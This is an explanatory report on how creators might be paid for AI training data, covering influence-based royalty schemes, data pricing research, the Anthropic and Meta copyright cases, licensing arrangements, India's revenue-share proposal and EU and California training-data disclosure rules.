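The team tested the scheme with a few owners at a time. For images, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the work of four painters, and separately on the logos of four brands. For text, they fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter model on combinations of five collections. When the output was a medical abstract, the collection of medical abstracts earned the most, and a collection of European Parliament proceedings had a negative value.

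When the output was a logo for Coca-Cola or DHL, which were not among the four brands, the shares were nearly equal. Wang and colleagues expected this, since the output had no direct tie to any of the four. But the shares always add up to 100%, so the owners divide the whole pool even if they contributed almost nothing. The researchers think the scheme would work best with a few owners, because very small sources would get minimal and possibly noisy shares.

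### A price before training

*Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) models a market in which sellers, such as people who write training examples, set their prices first. Before training, each buyer chooses the datasets that offer the most value above their price, within its budget. Everyone can see an estimate of how much each dataset would improve each buyer's model.

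A seller's best price is always the most that one of the buyers would pay. That amount is the dataset's added value to the buyer or the money the buyer has available, whichever is smaller. Suppose a dataset is worth $8 to one buyer, who can afford it, and $5 to another, who has only $3. The seller charges $8 and sells only to the first buyer, because charging $3 would bring in just $6 from both.

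Zhang and colleagues argue that lower prices eventually hurt buyers too, because good sellers leave. In their simulations, a seller's chance of staying for another round is the price it receives divided by its fair price. At half the fair price, about 3% of sellers would remain after five rounds. If a buyer pays everyone the same low price, the sellers with the most valuable data receive the smallest fraction of their fair price and leave fastest.

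The result depends heavily on this assumption, which the researchers did not test on real sellers. The fair price is also very favorable to sellers. With one buyer and one seller, it equals the smaller of the data's value to the buyer and the buyer's budget, so the buyer gains only when its budget is less than that value. In one of the researchers' examples, data worth 2 units sells for the buyer's budget of 1.

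The main simulation had two buyers and ten sellers over 100 rounds, and the largest models had about 1 billion parameters. The sellers offered sets of 300 training examples on mathematics, medicine or physical reasoning. Fair prices gave sellers the highest profits and the well-funded buyer the highest utility in the long run, but the buyer with a small budget initially did better with lower prices. The estimates of value were rough. On two of the datasets, influence scores had rank correlations of only 0.54 and 0.42 with the measured effect of training on each example for one step.

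Fairshare assumes the price always covers a seller's costs. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* finds that if a developer has to ask sellers what their costs are, payments based on leave-one-out effects or Shapley values don't ensure truthful answers, and it proposes a payment rule from auction theory that does.

### A fixed fee when the measurement is poor

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, designed a scheme for music that takes measurement error into account. A platform pays each creator

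f + ρ × â × π,

where f is a fixed fee, ρ is the royalty rate, â is the measured contribution of the creator's whole catalog, and π is the platform's revenue. The recommended royalty rate is I/α, limited to values between 0 and 1. I measures how well the score tracks the true contribution, and α measures how much the creator dislikes unpredictable income.

If the measured score is the true contribution plus independent noise, then I = s/(1 + s), where s is the variance of the true contribution divided by the variance of the noise. When the two variances are equal, I is 0.5, and a creator with α = 2 gets a royalty rate of 25%. When the noise variance is 20 times that of the true contribution, the rate falls to about 2.4%, so almost all of the creator's pay should come from the fixed fee.

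This formula is for a platform or regulator that wants payments to follow contributions. The researchers prove that a platform interested only in immediate profit would offer a fixed fee, however accurate the scores were, because if it paid royalties it would have to compensate creators for the risk that they fluctuate.

To measure the noise, the team fine-tuned an audio model on the catalogs of 22 artists and retrained it 22 times, leaving out one catalog each time. They compared the measured effects on 200 outputs with the scores from EK-FAC and another influence method, D-TRAK. At most one of the 22 catalogs had scores accurate enough for a royalty to be better than a fixed fee. In a similar test with 100 artists and a model that writes melodies and harmonies, none did. The audio model's signal-to-noise ratio would have to be 25 to 40 times as high to gain half the benefit of perfect attribution.

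The two audio methods, EK-FAC and D-TRAK, ranked contributions about equally well, but their scores differed by a factor of roughly 1,000. If the factor were the same for every artist, it would cancel out when a platform divided a fixed pool. But for six artists under EK-FAC and three under D-TRAK, higher scores went with lower true contributions, and rescaling the pool cannot correct that.

### Checking the payments

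Keating and colleagues note that researchers, attribution companies, and organizations that collect royalties for creators have all called for payment by influence. Creators can't check such payments without access to the training data and the model, so for a closed commercial system they would have to rely on figures from the company that runs it or on an independent auditor with access.

Even a perfect audit would not stop a developer from reducing the payments. Keating and colleagues gave their hypothetical auditor the authentic training data, the deployed model and full control of the method. They trained a small model on 20 books, 15 of which were eligible for payment. For each of 1,000 points in the model's output, the 1,000 training examples with the highest influence scores shared the payment equally. The 15 eligible books initially earned 72 cents of every dollar, about what they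 would have earned from an equal split among all 20.

The researchers then trained the model further on the paid books while making it unlearn the free ones. Text that a model has learned well produces smaller gradients than unlearned text, and smaller gradients tend to lower a text's influence score. The authors' share fell to 26 cents under TRAK and 60 cents under LoGra. A language-model judge matched the model's output to the right book 82% of the time, up from 67%. But the model's accuracy in predicting unseen text from the paid books fell from 68% to 48%, so the developer also lost some of the books' value. Further training on the paid books alone, which a developer might do for ordinary reasons, reduced payments by 7% to 9%.

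### Dividing $1,000

Suppose a developer sets aside $1,000 for the creators behind one answer, and the model has 10,000 training documents from ten sources. Grosse and colleagues found that the top 1% of sequences held between 12% and 52% of the positive influence on an answer. In this example, the top 1% is 100 documents. A specialist website owns 60 of them, a large publisher owns 20, and the other eight sources own the remaining 20. For simplicity, each of the top documents has the same influence, and each of the other documents has the same smaller influence.

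| Rule | Specialist website (100 documents) | Large publisher (5,000 documents) | Eight other sources (4,900 documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By influence, top 1% holds 12% | $76 | $467 | $458 |
| By influence, top 1% holds 52% | $314 | $345 | $341 |
| Equally per document | $10 | $500 | $490 |
| Equally per source | $100 | $100 | $800 |

(The first row adds up to $1,001 because of rounding.) The website earns 8 to 31 times as much when paid by influence as it would from an equal split per document. Its payment varies by a factor of four across the measured range of concentration.

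The payments per document are much smaller in a realistic corpus. If a developer searched 10 million sequences, the top 1% would be 100,000 sequences. Their creators would share between $120 and $520, or about 0.1 to 0.5 cents per sequence, even though this pool is unusually large for a single answer.

Now suppose the developer sets aside $1,000 for each of 100 different answers, and the top 1% of documents holds 52% of the influence every time. If the same 100 documents lead for every answer, the website gets about $31,400 of the $100,000. If each answer has its own 100 leading documents, every document leads once and earns $10 in total. The website's 100 documents then earn $1,000, the same as they would from an equal split per document, but the developer also has to pay for 100 influence searches.

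Ruis and colleagues' results suggest that a document demonstrating a mathematical procedure tends to influence answers to many questions, while a document stating a fact influences answers to only a few. Payment by influence could therefore give a few writers of clear worked examples a steady income, while people who write factual text would earn occasional small sums.

### What one book is worth

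Thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books without permission. An expert witness for Meta described the effect of a single book on standard benchmarks as less than 0.06%, "a meaningless change no different from noise", according to a Vanity Fair article quoted in a blog post by Nick Vincent (2025).

An effect too small to measure may not be zero. If each book's true effect were only 0.00006%, a thousandth of the measurable limit, a million books would still have a total effect of 60%, provided that the effects added up. Books also overlap, which makes each one look less important than its share of the total. Suppose a model's benchmark score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in the number of books. Going from one book to 100,000 then adds 50 points, but removing one of the 100,000 lowers the score by only about 0.00004 points. Adding up that loss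 for every book gives a total of just 4.3 points. The books' Shapley values would add up to all 50 points, but each would still be only 0.0005 points.

Meta's figure can therefore be correct for every book and still be a poor measure of the books' combined influence. Vincent argues that the right group to measure depends on how well creators can organize and bargain together, which is not a technical question. An author acting alone has almost no leverage, but all authors together could withhold every book. Vincent suggests calculating values for firms, groups of firms, economic sectors and perhaps interest groups.

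In June 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* (2025), even though the judge found plenty of evidence that training on books substantially improves a model's creativity and its ability to write long texts. The judge accepted that one book may be worth too little to justify negotiating a separate deal, but expected developers to license large numbers of books at once if they needed permission. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licenses before it turned to online libraries of pirated books.

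The authors lost mainly because they had no meaningful evidence that Llama's output would reduce sales of their books. The judge did not count their lost license fees as harm, because then copyright owners would win on the question of harm in every such case. The decision applies only to these thirteen authors, and the judge wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. The most important question in such cases is how the model affects the market for the books, which is separate from how much any one book improved the model.

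Publishers can sue over many more books at once. Fortune (2026) reported in May that five of them, including Hachette and Macmillan, were suing Meta.

### What creators would be rewarded for

Wührl and colleagues hope that attribution would encourage people to write what users need. That would be a benefit, since writers can't learn from a flat fee which subjects are in demand. But creators would also learn what raises their scores. An accurate page about a well-known subject might earn nothing if the model learned the facts early in training. Fragments such as a place name and a date, which often ranked highly in Sindlinger and colleagues' test, take much less work to write than an article. Creators could also copy their documents, or divide them among several companies to inflate their Shapley values, as Lee and colleagues warn.

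The Shapley Royalty Share can reward harmful text because it pays for documents that make an output more likely, whether or not the output is good. If a user paid for an answer containing dangerous medical advice, the owners of the text that led to that advice would earn the royalty. In Souly's experiment, whoever planted the 250 documents would collect nearly all the royalties for the gibberish they caused. A developer could refuse to pay for bad outputs, but someone would then have to judge the outputs as well as measure the influence.

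Negative influence is harder to deal with. Suppose a source raises the log-probability of one good answer by 10 and lowers that of another good answer by 10. If the developer sets negative values to zero separately for each answer, the source earns a royalty on the first and loses nothing on the second. But if the developer charged sources for negative influence, someone who wrote an article debunking a popular myth would owe money whenever the model repeated the myth, because the article makes the model less likely to repeat it.

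Creators may also care how predictable their income is. Zhang and colleagues' model of the music market implies that if a platform offers everyone the same contract, the artists who can earn the most elsewhere leave first. These are often the artists with the most distinctive styles, who are the hardest to replace. Individual contracts could prevent this, but they require an accurate score for each artist. Competition gives platforms only a weak incentive to develop one. In the same model, a platform with less accurate scores than its leading competitor gains nothing from improving them until it overtakes that competitor.

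### The cost of measuring small sums

A royalty system makes sense only if measuring contributions costs much less than the payments. Choe and colleagues report that LoGra processed data up to 6,500 times as fast as more compute-intensive methods, with an 8-billion-parameter model and a 1-billion-token dataset. But the largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on about 15,000 times as much text.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* avoids most of the cost by measuring each source's value on a logistic regression, a very simple classifier, instead of a language model. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* then multiplies the result by

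(N_proxy / N_target)^0.28,

where the two N's are the numbers of parameters in the classifier and the language model. For a classifier with 1,000 parameters and a language model with 7 billion, this factor is about 0.012. Since it is the same for every source, it has no effect on how the sources divide a fixed pool. The shares depend entirely on what helped the classifier.

Wang and colleagues propose calculating royalties for a random sample of outputs and scaling up the results. This should work well for a large publisher that contributes to many answers. But suppose a developer samples 10,000 of a billion answers, and an obscure author's work matters for 1,000 of the billion. The sample has a 99% chance of containing none of those 1,000 answers, and then the author gets nothing. If it contains one, the author gets about 100 times the right amount, so the payment is correct only on average.

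## How are creators paid without measuring influence?

Creators are currently paid for training data without anyone measuring their influence on the model. The amount depends on the number of works, a negotiated price or, in some proposals, the developer's revenue. If a few documents matter most, equal payments give their owners far too little and everyone else somewhat too much. This is hard to correct until someone can reliably identify those documents.

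### When developers have to pay

In the United States, a developer needs permission to copy a protected work unless the copying is fair use, an exception that courts apply case by case. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that AI companies' training on books was fair use, one in Kadrey, the authors' case against Meta, and the other in a case against Anthropic. Silicon Canals reports that Judge William Alsup, who ruled in the Anthropic case, found that training a model on the books was fair use but building a library from pirated copies was not.

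In September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's summaries of court cases to train a competing legal search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so developers of language models still don't know whether they have to pay. In a report quoted by Currier, the U.S. Copyright Office wrote that fair use doesn't cover commercial training on vast numbers of works to produce competing content, especially if the developer obtained the works illegally. But the office called government intervention premature and hoped that licensing markets would keep developing. The report was still a pre-publication version in July 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

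Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the owner opts out by reserving the right. The opt-out doesn't pay owners directly, but it lets them sell permission to copy their works. *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), from a committee of India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), objects that the opt-out has little value unless developers disclose their training data, because owners can't otherwise tell whether a developer ignored it.

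### About $3,000 per book

The largest payment so far is for piracy. Three authors accused Anthropic of downloading more than seven million books from pirate libraries, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), a federal judge approved the settlement on July 20, 2026.

The settlement covers 482,460 listed works, and owners had claimed 440,490 of them by April. Every claimed work receives the same share of the fund after costs, about $3,000, whether it was a bestseller or sold 200 copies. The court compared this figure with the damages that American law sets for infringement, which range from $750 to $150,000 per work. At the maximum, Anthropic would have owed about $72 billion for the listed books. The judge thought the authors were better off with a guaranteed payment,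 because even a multi-billion-dollar verdict might not survive an appeal. The sum therefore depends on legal risk and the number of books.

For most books, the default is an equal split between author and publisher. Owners of educational works divide the money according to their contracts, and self-published authors keep all of it. Strauss (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Settlement Update* that the publisher Bloomsbury will receive about $21 million for its half of 14,087 titles. An author with one of those titles will get about $1,500. One objector, quoted by AI Law Wiki (2026), complained that publishers could get half of the money or more, although authors had brought the case. The judge overruled the objections.

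The first payments went out in the week of November 23. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) puts them at $2,203.56 per work, about 70% of the total. Anthropic's stock market listing in November made the last $450 million due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026).

News reports often describe the money as payment for training. Fortune (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic had used the pirated copies to train Claude. But Anthropic told the court that it did not train any of its commercially released models on files from the two pirate libraries. If that is correct, those copies had no influence on the released models, although Claude may have been trained on the same books from other sources. The authors are still entitled to the money because they gave up claims over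 how Anthropic acquired and copied their books.

The settlement also sets no price for future use. Authors gave up only claims about Anthropic's copying up to August 25, 2025, and kept any claims about what its models produce. Owners of books not on the list receive nothing but can still sue. One such group, which includes the novelist Laura Esquivel, sued Anthropic in June, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from June 2026* (2026).

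### Negotiated licenses

A license lets a copyright owner and an AI developer agree on a price. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in *Generative AI Licensing Isn't Just Possible, It's Essential* that this market already works. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for content to train its models. News Corp, the Associated Press, the Atlantic and the Financial Times have agreements with OpenAI, and Getty Images has licensed its photographs to several AI developers. In 2025, the News/Media Alliance counted more than 100 major public deals, according to MediaPost's *News/Media Alliance Tells Trump AI Should Be Built On Licensing*. Some websites also charge each time an AI company's software fetches a page, an arrangement called pay-per-crawl.

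The Copyright Alliance's best argument is that the size of the web doesn't excuse developers from paying for the parts they could easily license. It writes that copyright owners are not asking for a license for every scraped page. A few agreements can cover vast amounts of curated text, and new companies such as Created by Humans are trying to offer similar agreements for individual authors' work. The Alliance also rejects Meta's claim that any fair royalty would be tiny because a single work is insignificant. Small royalties can add up, as they did for the creator of the *Sesame Street* theme, who may have earned a few cents each time it was played.

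These deals are good evidence that developers can license large collections. They are weaker evidence of what the documents contribute to a model, because a license also buys other things. The Alliance mentions protection from lawsuits and the possibility of not having to disclose the training data. Copyhype (2026) reported that by June 2026 copyright owners had filed well over 100 AI cases in the United States, including one by nearly 400 local newspapers, so protection from lawsuits has become more valuable. A newspaper with a strong legal case may be paid more than a website with more useful text.

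A negotiated price also goes to whoever controls the collection. Reddit's users wrote the posts that Google pays for, but Google's contract is with Reddit. The review of deals from 2020 to 2025 found that most pay the original creators nothing. Pay-per-crawl fees depend on how often software fetches a page, not on what happens afterward. For one fee, a developer could fetch a page once and train on it 32 times. That much repetition greatly increased a document's effect in Banaei and colleagues' experiment.

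### Collective licenses

A collecting society licenses many owners' works together and distributes the money, so a developer doesn't have to find each owner. In the United States, the Copyright Clearance Center offers such licenses for AI, covering only owners who choose to join. Under extended collective licensing, a society can also license the works of owners who never joined. The society negotiates the price and divides the money by its own rules.

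DPIIT's committee sees two problems with the extended version. A society that controls a whole category of works could demand very high fees, which large developers could afford more easily than new ones. And some kinds of creators have no society, so developers would still have to find them individually.

Britain's copyright exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial use. In its *Written evidence (AIC0001)*, the Creative Rights in AI Coalition asks Parliament to support a voluntary licensing market, with transparency rules that let creators find out whether a developer used their work.

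### A share of revenue

India's committee proposed the most detailed compulsory scheme in December 2025. Developers could train on any protected work they can lawfully access, and owners could not refuse. In return, each developer would pay each year a fixed percentage of its worldwide revenue from the trained system. A government committee would set the rate and review it every three years. A new national body would collect the money and divide it among types of work, such as text, music and film, according to how much the developer used each type. Societies for each type would then pay the owners who had registered their works.

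The Indian committee rejected paying creators according to their works' influence on a model. It doubted that Shapley values, which Wang and colleagues' royalty scheme uses, could capture the complex interactions within a neural network, and it expected valuations of individual works to be speculative and cause disputes. A percentage of revenue requires no such measurement. Developers pay nothing until they earn revenue, which helps start-ups, and the pool grows if the models succeed. The obligation would also apply to companies already earning money from models trained on protected works.

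The committee cited an Indian case in which radio stations had to pay music owners 2% of their advertising revenue, but it did not propose a rate itself. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue paid 2%, or $200 million. If text made up half of its training data, $100 million would go to text. Dividing that equally among 10 million registered works would pay $10 per work per year, regardless of how much each work influenced the model's answers.

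CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, calls the proposal a digital services tax in disguise, because developers would pay a share of their global revenue regardless of how much Indian work they used. CCIA also warns that the scheme would reward quantity over quality. In its *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* (2026), the Takshashila Institution doubts that the money would reach creators, and points to an Indian welfare fund in which 52 billion rupees had accumulated without being paid out. The law professor Arul George Scaria expects only large copyright owners, such as music labels and major publishers, to benefit. Scaria also asks why anyone should need a license if training doesn't infringe copyright, and suggests calling the payment an AI tax and distributing it more widely.

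That last objection became stronger in July 2026, when the Delhi High Court issued an interim ruling in a case brought by the news agency ANI. The court found that training ChatGPT on ANI's content was not infringement (European Commission IP Helpdesk, *Delhi High Court Rules on ANI's Copyright Claims Against OpenAI*, 2026). It also thought that model development would become uneconomic if it required licenses from many sources (Thyagarajan, *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*). A single compulsory license would avoid that problem, but the ruling makes it harder to present the payment as compensation for infringement.

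The proposal seems to have stalled. The committee had promised a second paper by February 2026, but by October it had not prepared one and had gone silent, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

Similar ideas exist in Europe, but none is law. DPIIT's paper describes two studies commissioned by the European Parliament. One drafted a legal provision that would permit training in exchange for a payment that creators could not sign away. The payment would depend on the scale of use, the nature of the works and the commercial value of the model. The other recommended replacing the opt-out with a compulsory license and setting the royalty at the lowest rate that keeps creators producing new work. This rate could be set without knowing what any past work contributed to a model. It would require evidence about how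 creators respond to income, which is also hard to get but doesn't require access to one.

The advocacy group Open Future has also proposed a payment based on revenue from deployed models. Its *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) welcomes the Indian plan's similar approach but criticizes it for paying only copyright owners. A levy could also support other sources of knowledge that models depend on, such as public-domain health leaflets.

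### The case against requiring permission

Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, argues for keeping the European opt-out. The Lisbon Council, a think tank, published the brief, and Meta paid for the research. Biga mainly argues that if every piece of content needs a license, too many owners can block its use and a valuable resource goes underused, a problem economists call the tragedy of the anticommons. Biga adds that copyright still protects creators when a model's output copies their work, and that developers can move to countries with looser rules.

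Biga estimates that by 2035, the opt-out would preserve €942 billion of additional GDP in the European Union compared with a system that requires permission in advance, and that having no restrictions would add another €258 billion. These figures call for caution because of who funded them and because they assume that licensing would substantially slow AI development, which is the main point in dispute. The anticommons argument doesn't apply to a compulsory license such as India's, which would not give anyone a veto, but Biga also opposes mandatory fees, arguing that they could stifle a young industry.

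An owner who refuses to license a document does little harm if the developer can easily do without it. The main problem is then the cost of contacting millions of owners. If a few documents are indispensable, the developer has fewer owners to contact, but each can demand a high price. Most of the evidence on ordinary answers suggests that developers can easily do without any one document. The cost of finding owners is therefore a better argument against individual licensing than the danger of a veto, and collective licenses reduce that cost.

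### If a few documents matter most

Suppose a settlement pays $3 million for 1,000 books, or $3,000 each. The table shows what each book would earn if payment were proportional to influence instead, for different shares of total influence held by the top ten books. The last two rows use the lowest and highest concentrations that Grosse and colleagues found for the top 1% of sequences.

| Influence held by the top ten books | Each of the top ten | Each of the other 990 |
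|---|---|---|
| 1% (evenly spread) | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 12% | $36,000 | $2,667 |
| 52% | $156,000 | $1,455 |

In the last row, a flat payment gives the ten most influential authors about 2% of what they would get if paid by influence, and gives the others about twice what they would get. But if different books have the most influence on different answers, the totals could be close to those in the first row, and a flat payment would then almost exactly match payment by influence.

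When influence is concentrated, equal payment may be less accurate than payment based on even a poor score. In the last row, equal payment sends $1.53 million to the wrong people. If a developer used a score that correctly identified only three of the top ten books, and paid $156,000 to each of the ten it selected, about $1.08 million would be misdirected. However, seven ordinary authors would each receive $156,000 by mistake, and seven of the most influential would get $1,455 each. Most people would probably find this less fair than a flat payment, and authors would have a strong incentive to game the score. A fixed fee with a small royalty, as Zhang and colleagues propose for music, is a reasonable compromise if the score is somewhat informative.

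Equal payment also requires deciding what to count. The Anthropic settlement pays per title, so a short picture book earns as much as an encyclopedia. This was hard to exploit because the books already existed when the parties drew up the list. A scheme that pays every year for each registered work would be easier to exploit, since an owner could divide one book into twenty or register large amounts of machine-written text. CCIA's warning about quantity therefore matters more for a permanent royalty than for a settlement over past copying.

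Paying by token count creates a different bias. India's plan divides the pool among types of work by how much the developer used them. If a collecting society applied the same rule to individual sources, post-training documents would earn their creators very little because they make up a small share of the tokens, even though they may have a large effect on how the model behaves. Authors commissioned to write these documents are better protected because they can agree on a price before delivering them.

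Of these arrangements, only negotiation could pay the owner of a very influential source what the source is worth to the developer, and only if it is hard to replace and the owner knows that it matters. The developer has the advantage on both points. It can train small models with and without a collection before making an offer, which the owner usually can't do. A publisher's archive may also be easier to replace than it looks, because copies and quotations of its articles appear elsewhere on the web. For the same reason, opting out may not stop a model from learning from a well-known work.

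A compulsory license shifts money from the owners of unique, influential archives to the authors of ordinary web pages. Archive owners can no longer refuse a license, so they lose the chance to charge a high price, while the authors receive small payments that no developer would have bothered to negotiate. A government could reduce the archive owners' loss by letting owners of large collections negotiate a supplement based on tests that both sides can repeat. An equal payment is easier to defend for the millions of individual authors whose shares nobody can measure, provided that the rules prevent them from multiplying their works to collect more.

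## What do data transparency laws make developers disclose?

Creators can hardly negotiate a license or enforce an opt-out if they don't know what a developer trained on. The European Union and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. These summaries cover datasets and, in Europe, the most heavily scraped websites, but neither law requires a developer to reveal whether it used a particular book, article or drawing. Several proposals would require this, but apparently none had become law by December 2026.

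### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models, a category that includes large language models. Anyone who offers one in the EU must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, even if the model is free and open. The form they have to fill in is part of the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers every stage from pretraining to post-training and sorts the data by origin:

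| Origin of the data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets that anyone can download | The name of each large dataset and a link to it, with a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from copyright owners | Whether the developer has such licenses, and for which media (text, images and so on) |
| Other private datasets | Their names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
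| Websites the developer scraped | The crawlers' names and behavior, the collection dates, the kinds of sites, and a list of top domains |
| Users of the developer's products | Whether it trained on their data, and which products the data came from |
| Output of AI models | The names of the models if they are on the market, otherwise information about them |
| Anything else, such as examples written by hired workers | A description in ordinary prose |

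The list of domains (website addresses such as example.com) is the most specific part. The developer ranks all the domains it scraped by the amount of content it took from each and lists the top 10%. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms. A developer that scraped a million domains would have to list 100,000 of them, or 1,000 if it were a small company. A domain below the cutoff could still contain documents with a large effect on the model. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell the owner of an unlisted site, on request, whether they scraped it.

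The domain rule covers only pages that the developer scraped itself or had someone scrape for it. Many developers also train on the public copies of the web released by Common Crawl, a nonprofit. These count as public datasets, so the developer names the dataset but not the websites in it. A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the public data the developer used in that medium, so at most 33 text datasets can qualify.

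Developers report the total amount of text in one of three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. One model in the middle range could therefore have 10,000 times as much training text as another. Olmo 3 would fall in this range, and its much smaller post-training set would not be listed separately.

To protect trade secrets, the Commission left out the exact mix of sources and how developers curate their data. In the last part of the form, developers describe how they respected opt-outs and removed illegal content, but not how they selected data to make the model more capable. A publisher could therefore learn that a developer scraped its site, but not how many times or at which stage the developer trained on the text.

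Licensed data gets the most protection from disclosure. The Commission reasons that copyright owners already know about their own contracts. A publisher or platform that signed a contract does know about it, but the people who wrote the text, such as Reddit's users, may not.

### Enforcement in Europe

The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Developers have until August 2, 2027, to publish summaries for models that were already on the market by then. If they can't recover some information about these older models without disproportionate effort, they must identify and justify the gaps. A developer that trains a model on additional data must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A company that modifies someone else's model enough to count as its provider has to describe only the data it added.

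The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the office does not check whether a developer trained on a particular work, so copyright owners have to pursue that question themselves, through mediation or the courts.

The office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on August 24. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such developers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. Mätzler thinks the office now expects developers to have their documentation ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could be important for training data because an employee may be the only person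 able to tell that a summary leaves something out.

### The first European summaries

The law initially had little effect on the largest companies. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, as well as a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that Microsoft had not labeled as a summary under the Act. They graded all five on up to 242 points, such as whether the developer had given a contact address. "Transparency" measured how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information was, and "usefulness" how easy it was to find and understand:

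| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

Microsoft's document lacked whole sections. In answer to the form's question about the use of public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

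A developer can earn a high grade by filling in the form well, even if it reveals little. Bria AI reported training only on licensed data, which the form requires almost no information about, so it could earn an A for usefulness with very little detail. The evaluators also worked from the published documents, so a developer that left out an embarrassing dataset could still have received a good grade.

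OpenAI published summaries shortly before enforcement began. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated July 29, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30. The timing suggests that the threat of fines mattered more than the duty to publish, which had applied to new models for almost a year. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed on September 2. OpenAI says that this summary's statements about the types and quantities of data also apply to all later releases in the model's life cycle. The Commission allows one summary to cover several versions only if their separate summaries would be identical, so a later version trained on substantially different data would need an update.

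Companies appear to have been disclosing less before enforcement started. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a broader measure compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the drop may be due to new indicators and the addition of less open companies.

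### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data since January 1, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics the summary must cover. Developers must describe the datasets' sources or owners, how the datasets serve the system's purpose, and the number and types of data points they contain. They must also disclose whether the data includes anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether it contains personal information or aggregate information about consumers. The summary must also cover any cleaning or processing, the period of collection, the dates of first use, and the use of synthetic data.

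California's AB 2013 covers many more companies than the few that build large models from scratch. It defines training to include testing, validating and fine-tuning, as quoted in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. Companies that substantially modify or fine-tune a model also have to comply, according to Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026). This is sensible, since a few thousand fine-tuning examples can greatly change a model's behavior. The law applies to systems released since January 1, 2022, including free ones. It exempts systems used only for security, for operating aircraft, or for national defense on behalf of a federal agency. It has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open models, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training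 data?* (2026).

AB 2013 does not include a penalty, so California would probably have to sue under its Unfair Competition Law. The state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosure rule.

Most of the first disclosures were very general. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems together. It lists the sources as public data, partner data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and it gives the size as "trillions of tokens". Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) goes through the topics one by one, but describes its sources only as publicly accessible, licensed and proprietary datasets. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave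 details about particular datasets. Goodwin (2026), a law firm, expects other developers to base their disclosures on those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Such a summary is of little use to an individual creator. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok, xAI's chatbot, was trained on one of her drawings. At best, she would learn a dataset's name and collection dates, and would then have to search the dataset herself. A disclosure as general as OpenAI's wouldn't give her even the name and dates.

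### xAI's challenge

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California in December 2025 to block the law, although it has also posted a summary. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets, forces it to speak, and is too vague to follow. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement against xAI while the case continues. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard arguments on November 18. According to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision by November 28. The law remains in effect, and the appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a decision for xAI would not finally settle whether the law is constitutional.

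The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and trade secrets can count as property. xAI says that competitors could learn what data to collect from even a partial list of its sources. California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

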